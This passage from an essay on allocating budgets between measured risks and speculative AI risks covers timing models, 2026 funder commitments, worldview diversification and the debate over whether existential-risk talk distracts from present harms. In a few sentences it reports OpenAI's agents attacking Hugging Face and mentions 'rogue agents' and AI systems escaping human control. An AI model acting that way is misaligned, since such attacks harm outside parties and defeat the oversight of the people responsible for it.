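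These arguments do not apply to a single attack from which nobody can recover. The reactive defender in Barth's model needs many attacks to learn from, and the guarantee means almost nothing after one. In the weakest-link example, the company must survive each attack with enough money and time to repair the damage. If the first attack cost $30 million instead of $0.5 million, waiting would cost $32.2 million. Waiting also has no value as a real option if the catastrophe itself is what resolves the uncertainty.

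A planner can still learn from smaller failures, including other people's. The Hugging Face attack was serious enough to change estimates but did not prevent anyone from responding. People disagree about whether survivable AI disasters would come before an unrecoverable one, so a planner who relies on waiting should give some reason to expect survivable ones first.

### Work that has to start early

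For some defences, waiting for a warning means starting too late. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord considered when to do different kinds of work on existential risk, meaning threats such as human extinction. He began with a reason to delay, which he called nearsightedness. People who work on a distant danger may choose the wrong danger or the wrong solution. He thought it plausible that specific research done now could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

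Some work is nonetheless more valuable early. An organisation heading in the wrong direction gains more by changing course early. Training and better management bring benefits for longer if they start early. The gains from fundraising and recruitment can grow over time, and Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early might produce a hundred hours of work later. Research may also have to proceed in stages, each building on the last, so adding people at the end can't make up for lost time. Ord was least certain about this last reason, because the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most.

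He therefore recommended building up money, skills and influence over the next decade and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or attracts other people to the field. This suggests that an organisation should hire staff and set up incident reporting before buying a safeguard for one particular AI design.

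Ord based his timing partly on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. If AI arrives sooner than people expected in 2014, early investments have less time to grow and specific research becomes more urgent.

Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that scenarios in which AI arrives soon might deserve more attention, even if they are unlikely. Today's researchers would be nearly the only people able to work on the dangers in time, so each additional unit of work may do more good than if AI arrives late, when many others will have had time to help.

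He compared *S*, where roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with *L*, where it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. Nobody knows how difficult either safety problem is, so he assumed that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work. An extra unit of work then adds an amount proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the work that people will do before they need the solution. The value of extra work on *S* relative to extra work on *L* is

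*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = [*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*)] × [*n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*)] × [*r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)],

where *p* is the probability of each scenario and *n* is how relevant today's work will be to it.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median estimates were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work. Multiplying them gives 3.3, so extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work on later AI.

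His other model makes the opposite assumption about growth. Work on each problem attracts more work, so raising the total by 1% now keeps it 1% higher until people need the solution. The comparison then depends on *h*, the amount of work already done:

*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = [*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*)] × [*h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*)].

The researchers' median for the last ratio was 3, which gives 0.66. Under this model, extra work on late AI was about one and a half times as valuable as extra work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two results and drew only a weak conclusion in favour of early scenarios.

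These estimates reflect the views a handful of people held at the time, and those views differed widely. The first result would range from 0.12, using the lowest answer to each question, to 153, using the highest.

### Short timelines or broad ones

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% interval that runs from 3 to 100 years away. He argues that everyone should have a similarly broad range, because well-informed people disagree and many are themselves unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for predicting early arrival, considers 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then, and his 80% interval extends beyond 2050.

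More than half of Ord's probability falls within 20 years, so Cotton-Barratt's ratio of probabilities would now be above 1 instead of 0.22. If the other medians still held, Cotton-Barratt's two results would be at least 15 and 3, and both would favour early scenarios. But those medians probably don't hold, because many more people now work on AI that might arrive soon.

Ord thinks planners can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until the events are happening, when only the crudest responses will be possible. He wants governments and academics to prepare more for AI arriving early. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk focus too much on early arrival and neglect long-term projects. If AI arrives in 2035, different companies may be leading and China may have overtaken the West in chips, so plans that depend on today's leaders may be of little use.

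Someone who accepts all of Ord's uncertainty can still argue that most people should focus on short timelines, because only people working now can prepare for early scenarios, while later researchers can work on late ones. Ord partly agrees. He says that direct work on AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

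Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic assumption can show how far the reply goes. Suppose 100 people work on AI risk today and accept Ord's 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. If it arrives later, newcomers will have added the work of *F* more people. If the early and late problems are equally hard, and work on one doesn't help with the other, the number of today's people who should prepare for early arrival is

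0.2 × (100 + *F*), up to a maximum of 100.

If no newcomers join, 20 of today's 100 people should prepare for early arrival, in line with its 20% probability. If newcomers will add the work of 300 people, 80 of today's 100 should do so. Most of today's workforce should therefore prepare for early arrival if newcomers will add more than one and a half times as much work as today's workforce does.

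The answer changes if today's long-term projects cause some of the growth. If each person who prepares for late arrival eventually produces three people's worth of work, through students or a new organisation, only 40 of the 100 should prepare for early arrival. So two people who agree on the odds can disagree about how many should prepare for early arrival if one expects the field to grow anyway and the other thinks its growth depends on what people do now.

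## How real budgets are divided and how to spot a bad split

Coefficient Giving, the American funder discussed near the start, pays for work on both kinds of threat. In July 2026 it raised its commitment for the year to GiveWell's recommended programmes from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell looks for health programmes with strong evidence, such as malaria prevention. By September, Coefficient Giving was also on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to AI safety and security. Its spending on a measured threat and on a mostly speculative one is therefore about equal, although it seems to have set the two amounts separately.

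### Why one funder raised both

Coefficient Giving explains in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it is giving more now mainly because it expects other donors, and its own main backer Good Ventures, to have much more to give in the coming years. Once that money arrives, saving a life will cost more because donors will already have funded the cheapest opportunities, so it makes sense to spend sooner. Charities also need time to grow before they can use larger sums. The funder describes the increase as a one-off surge.

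Coefficient Giving also halved its standard for global health grants, from about 2,000 units of benefit per dollar to 1,000. It estimates that 1,000 units equal about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale. GiveWell had just lowered its minimum from 8 to 6 on that scale. Because GiveWell's minimum was still higher, the rule of equal marginal returns gave a reason to move money to GiveWell. Coefficient Giving had used the same rule to choose the original allocation in December 2025.

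A speculative forecast about AI also helped to increase this year's spending on malaria. If advanced AI goes well, it could make the world so much richer that poor countries need less aid later, which is a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner.

The AI budget has grown quickly too. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Coefficient Giving is committing more because powerful AI may arrive within a few years and new organisations need time to grow before other donors' money arrives. Some grants cover several years, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, so yearly spending may be less equal than the commitments suggest.

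Neither announcement compares the last dollar spent on AI with the last dollar spent on health. An outsider can check whether Coefficient Giving and GiveWell use similar standards for health, but not whether $1 billion is the right amount for AI.

### The AI safety field and the money it expects

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects figures for the main philanthropic funders as of 1 November.

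| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m |

Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own because it includes a broader fund for catastrophic risks. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is especially uncertain, because by November the foundation hadn't published a list of the grants it was finalising in June. Even so, giving has probably more than tripled in a year. It is still less than 0.01% of American GDP, while the optimal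 level in most of Jones's simulations was at least 1%. The total leaves out what governments and AI companies spend themselves.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* traces the estimate to Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion, which would produce $37 billion a year if donors gave away 10% annually. Ransohoff thinks annual giving could approach $100 billion if valuations double and donors give faster. At half the valuation and the same 10% rate, it would be $18.5 billion.

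Only part of this would go to any one field. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) points out that the new money for global health is the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share that donors give away soon, and the share of those gifts that goes to the field. If each is half what the funder expects, the field will receive an eighth of the forecast.

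TNW warns that if AI companies' valuations fell, the budget for examining them would shrink just as the case for doing so grew stronger. The budget probably would shrink, but a crash could also slow AI development, so the case might not grow stronger. The larger problem is that the same assets may also pay for future health grants, so a fall in AI shares could reduce both budgets at once.

### Present harms and public money

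Other foundations focus on harms that AI may already be causing. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a coalition of ten foundations that will spend the $500 million over five years on democracy, education, culture, work and security. They want the public to have more say in decisions that a handful of companies now make.

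Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first grants from the Humanity AI coalition's shared fund. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute for policy work on AI's effects on labour, climate and government. Another $3 million supports a project to give communities a voice in how AI is built and used. In September, Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for a further $10 million in grants to community-led projects.

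The coalition's $500 million averages $100 million a year, about a twentieth of what Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in 2026. This doesn't show that society neglects present harms, because banks, police forces and regulators also spend money on them. Some present harms are also unmeasured. Nobody has a record of losses from AI's effect on democracy comparable to a bank's record of fraud, so some of the coalition's grants are hard to value for the same reason as AI safety grants.

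The British government plans a nearly flat budget for its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The science and technology department (DSIT, 2025) gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations". The £240 million for those four years is about 0.4% of the research spending in the department's plan. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, gets £1.47 billion over the same period. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the £240 million comes from £2 billion for the government's AI plan, which also pays for a twentyfold expansion of public AI computing.

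With inflation at 2%, the institute's flat annual budget of £60 million would buy about 6% less in 2029/30 than in 2026/27. DSIT can move money between programmes and years, so the plan isn't final, but nothing in it indicates that the budget would grow if the threat did.

### Giving each outlook its own share

Coefficient Giving practises worldview diversification, which means dividing money among several outlooks that each favour a different kind of giving, instead of trying to judge every grant by one measure. Its *Worldview Diversification* describes four outlooks, which emphasise measurable gains in health and wellbeing, the prevention of global catastrophes, scientific progress, and the welfare of animals as well as people. According to *OpenPhil's update on cause prioritization*, written when the funder was still Open Philanthropy, a single measure would probably put nearly all the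 money behind one outlook.

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky argued numerically for spreading the money. He guessed that in fields such as AI risk, beyond a certain point, ten times as much money achieves only about twice as much. Suppose one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, so that a fixed sum achieves 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under any other. Putting ten such sums into the best one achieves 10 units, while putting one sum into each achieves 5 + 9, or 14. With these returns, an equal split beats concentration as long as the best worldview is less than nine times as good as each of the others.

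This is a good argument for spreading money, but not for equal or fixed shares. If returns follow a smooth curve with the same property, the ideal split gives the best worldview about 53% of the money and achieves 15.7 units. Calculating that split requires putting the worldviews on a common scale, which Karnofsky doubted was always possible.

Karnofsky therefore added an argument that doesn't need a common scale. People with different values who didn't yet know which of them would be rich might agree that anyone who ended up with far more money than the others should fund everyone's causes up to the point of diminishing returns. On his figures, the rich person would achieve half as much for their own cause, but the others would be far better off than if they had received nothing.

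*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* argues that giving each worldview a fixed share every year wastes money even by those worldviews' own standards. Suppose a funder gives health and AI safety $10 million each per year. At the margin, $1 million saves 200 lives or adds 10 points of safety this year, and saves 100 lives or adds 20 points next year. Moving $1 million from safety to health this year, and $1 million from health to safety next year, would save 100 more lives and add 10 more points in total. Both causes gain, so the funder can tell that this is better without deciding how many lives a point is worth.

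One commenter on the post suggests saving or borrowing across years within each worldview's own budget. Trading between worldviews is riskier. If concern about AI grows every year under one worldview, its budget might be topped up repeatedly with loans from the others that are never repaid. Separate budgets protect the others in case that worldview is badly wrong. This is a sensible reason to limit borrowing, but not to refuse a trade that clearly helps both sides.

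A company has less reason to use worldview diversification. Its security chief may disagree with colleagues about facts, but they are usually protecting the same organisation and can measure its losses in the same units.

### How other funders change the return

A foundation that wants to reduce everyone's losses should consider what others already spend on a threat. Suppose the organisation in the worked budget is such a foundation, and B's two possible losses are equally likely. The table shows how its best split changes when other funders pay for the same defences against B.

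| Others' spend on B | Loss averted by the foundation's first dollar on B | Foundation's spend on A | Foundation's spend on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50.50 | $1.88m | $4.12m |
| $3m | $3.16 | $2.96m | $3.04m |
| $10m | $0.42 | $5.48m | $0.52m |
| $12m | $0.30 | $6.00m | $0 |

When others spend $3 million on B, the foundation should move $1.08 million of its own money from B to A, so total spending on B rises by only $1.92 million. Someone who thinks B is an enormous threat can still be right to spend nothing on it if others have already bought the best defences.

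Relying on money that hasn't arrived is dangerous, though. If the foundation puts everything into A because it expects others to spend $12 million on B, but they spend nothing, the expected loss is $52.8 million instead of $15.4 million. Two foundations can easily both make this mistake if each expects the other to fund B.

GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) gives an example of falling marginal returns. GiveWell sets its minimum standard so that it expects to fund everything above it, and lowers the standard when it expects more money. It estimates that lowering the standard from 8 to 6 may allow about $90 million of extra grants this year. Donors whose alternatives score 7 on the same scale would have done better to fund GiveWell's weakest grants under the old standard, but might now do better to fund the alternatives.

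Donors disagree about how far to take this. In the discussion of *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, one person suggests that others can redirect their gifts this year because Coefficient Giving has covered most or all of GiveWell's expected grants. Another replies that this wrongly treats GiveWell's total as fixed. GiveWell's lower standard supports the reply, because GiveWell can use extra money, although each extra dollar does less good than before.

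More money may also not help if nobody has time to spend it well. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that for each grantmaker Coefficient Giving doesn't hire, millions of dollars usually sit unused for another year. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million, but could find only three named staff there working on AI resilience. In that situation, paying for another grantmaker may be worth more than adding to the grant budget.

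### Whether speculative risks take money from present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). An essay in Scientific American accused AI companies of directing regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) makes the more practical argument that urgent harms should come first because researchers have limited resources.

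El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, alleges a "dual misallocation", in which urgent, observable harms such as job losses, bias and concentrated power are neglected while speculative ones such as misaligned superintelligence and self-improving AI dominate the debate. He argues that attention to the speculative harms diverts policy and funding, helps large companies avoid regulation, and persuades the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid a future disaster.

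El Louadi gives no figures for spending on either group. His example of misallocation is the rising cost of AI research and development, but that money mostly goes to making AI more capable, not to defence. His ratings also aren't enough to decide where money should go. He rates concentrated power as hard to reduce, which is a reason to doubt that extra spending on it would achieve much, even if the harm is real. He makes a stronger case against spending on superintelligence, which he rates as nearly impossible to work on now. If that is true, extra money would achieve almost nothing. Two fixed groups can also go out of date. Eight months after he wrote, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was neither a superintelligent takeover nor one of his observable harms.

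The usual reply is that the two concerns support each other. An article in TIME notes that independent audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also catch AI systems that escape human control. Even some critics of existential-risk arguments accept part of this. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that tackling present problems would reduce long-term risks without making extinction a global priority. Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, disputes the charge of distraction, suggesting that concern about AI catastrophe might take attention from subjects unrelated to AI, or lead people to notice AI's other harms.

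Audits defend against both measured threats and speculative risks, so both sides can reasonably want to fund them. But much spending has only one use. A dollar spent on research into controlling superhuman systems can't also compensate someone whom a biased algorithm turned down for a loan, so people who worry about both problems still have to divide the money between them.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether people worry about both AI's existential risks and its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about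 immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in one style so that style wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

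| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the figure in bold remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and that effect is in the opposite direction from what distraction would produce. The 0.42-point fall in perceived impact narrowly missed significance (adjusted *p* = 0.051) and did not appear in the larger third study. In every group of that study, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

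This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public care less about present harms. It can't show what happens to budgets, because participants could raise every rating at once, while a funder with a fixed budget can spend more on one risk only by spending less on something else. The experiments measured immediate reactions, so they can't rule out a slower effect from years of news coverage, and they didn't study the officials and grantmakers who divide the money.

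The available budgets don't clearly show diversion either. Coefficient Giving greatly increased both its AI and its health spending in 2026, and the Humanity AI foundations committed $500 million to present concerns while existential risk was getting plenty of attention. But speculative risks could still have taken some money, because budgets for present problems might otherwise have grown more. A better test would follow funders with fixed totals for several years and check whether present-harm grants fell when speculative grants rose. Neither El Louadi nor Hoes and Gilardi have such data.

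### Six signs of a bad split

A planner can check one organisation's budget for common mistakes much more easily than a whole field's.

| Mistake | Visible sign | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Funding what is easy to count | Threats without a loss figure get nothing | A rough range for every serious threat |
| Funding what is vivid | Spending jumps after a news story, but nobody has changed an estimate | The estimate before and after the story |
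| Letting an interested party set the bounds | The team that would get the money chose the highest figure | A range from someone with nothing to gain |
| A speculative budget that no evidence could cut | Quiet years and incidents both become reasons to spend more | A written result that would lower it |
| A measured budget that never shrinks | Each year's figure is last year's plus a percentage | The loss that the last $500,000 averted |
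| Triggers that nobody watches | Nobody knows who last checked the measurement | A name, a date and proof that the money is still there |

A preference for countable results can be subtle. Berger sees GiveWell's grants as modestly valuable diversification because they are safer and have more evidence behind them. A colleague thinks the cost-effectiveness comparison already accounts for this. If so, giving extra credit for good evidence would count it twice. AI safety budgets can have a similar problem if people treat the amount spent as a measure of success. Coefficient Giving calls its own spending totals only "a proxy".

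A dramatic incident can be a good reason to spend more, but often not much more. Suppose an attack convinces the organisation in the worked budget to double its estimate of B's average loss, from $50.5 million to $101 million. The best spend on B rises only from $4.12 million to $4.72 million, so the new estimate alone would not justify doubling B's budget.

Interested parties can distort either side of the budget. A fraud team that estimates how many cases go unreported also helps set its own funding. Some AI safety funders have rules to limit such conflicts. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving by default donates its stakes in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so it doesn't profit from the policies it supports. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, owns a large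 stake in OpenAI and plans to fund work on model safety.

Karnofsky described people who would focus on the far future even if the arguments for doing so had a more than 99% chance of being wrong, because so much would be at stake if they were right. He thought this left them no realistic possibility of changing their minds. They could reply that the stakes are large enough to outweigh the low probability, and that a year without a disaster is weak evidence about the risk of a rare one. But even if nothing could lower their estimate of the threat, failed tests of a safeguard should lower their estimate of what spending on it achieves.

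Budgets for measured threats should change with the evidence too. If better software cut A's undefended loss from $16 million to $9 million, the best amount to spend on A would fall from $1.88 million to $1.37 million. A manager who expects to lose that half a million dollars has little reason to report the improvement, so someone outside the team should check the figures.

A trigger that nobody checks can be worse than having no plan. In the earlier example with a $30 million loss, the moderate trigger had an expected cost of $3.62 million. Without checks, the organisation still pays $0.5 million for preparation but never builds the defence in time, so the expected cost rises to $6.5 million, compared with $6 million for doing nothing.
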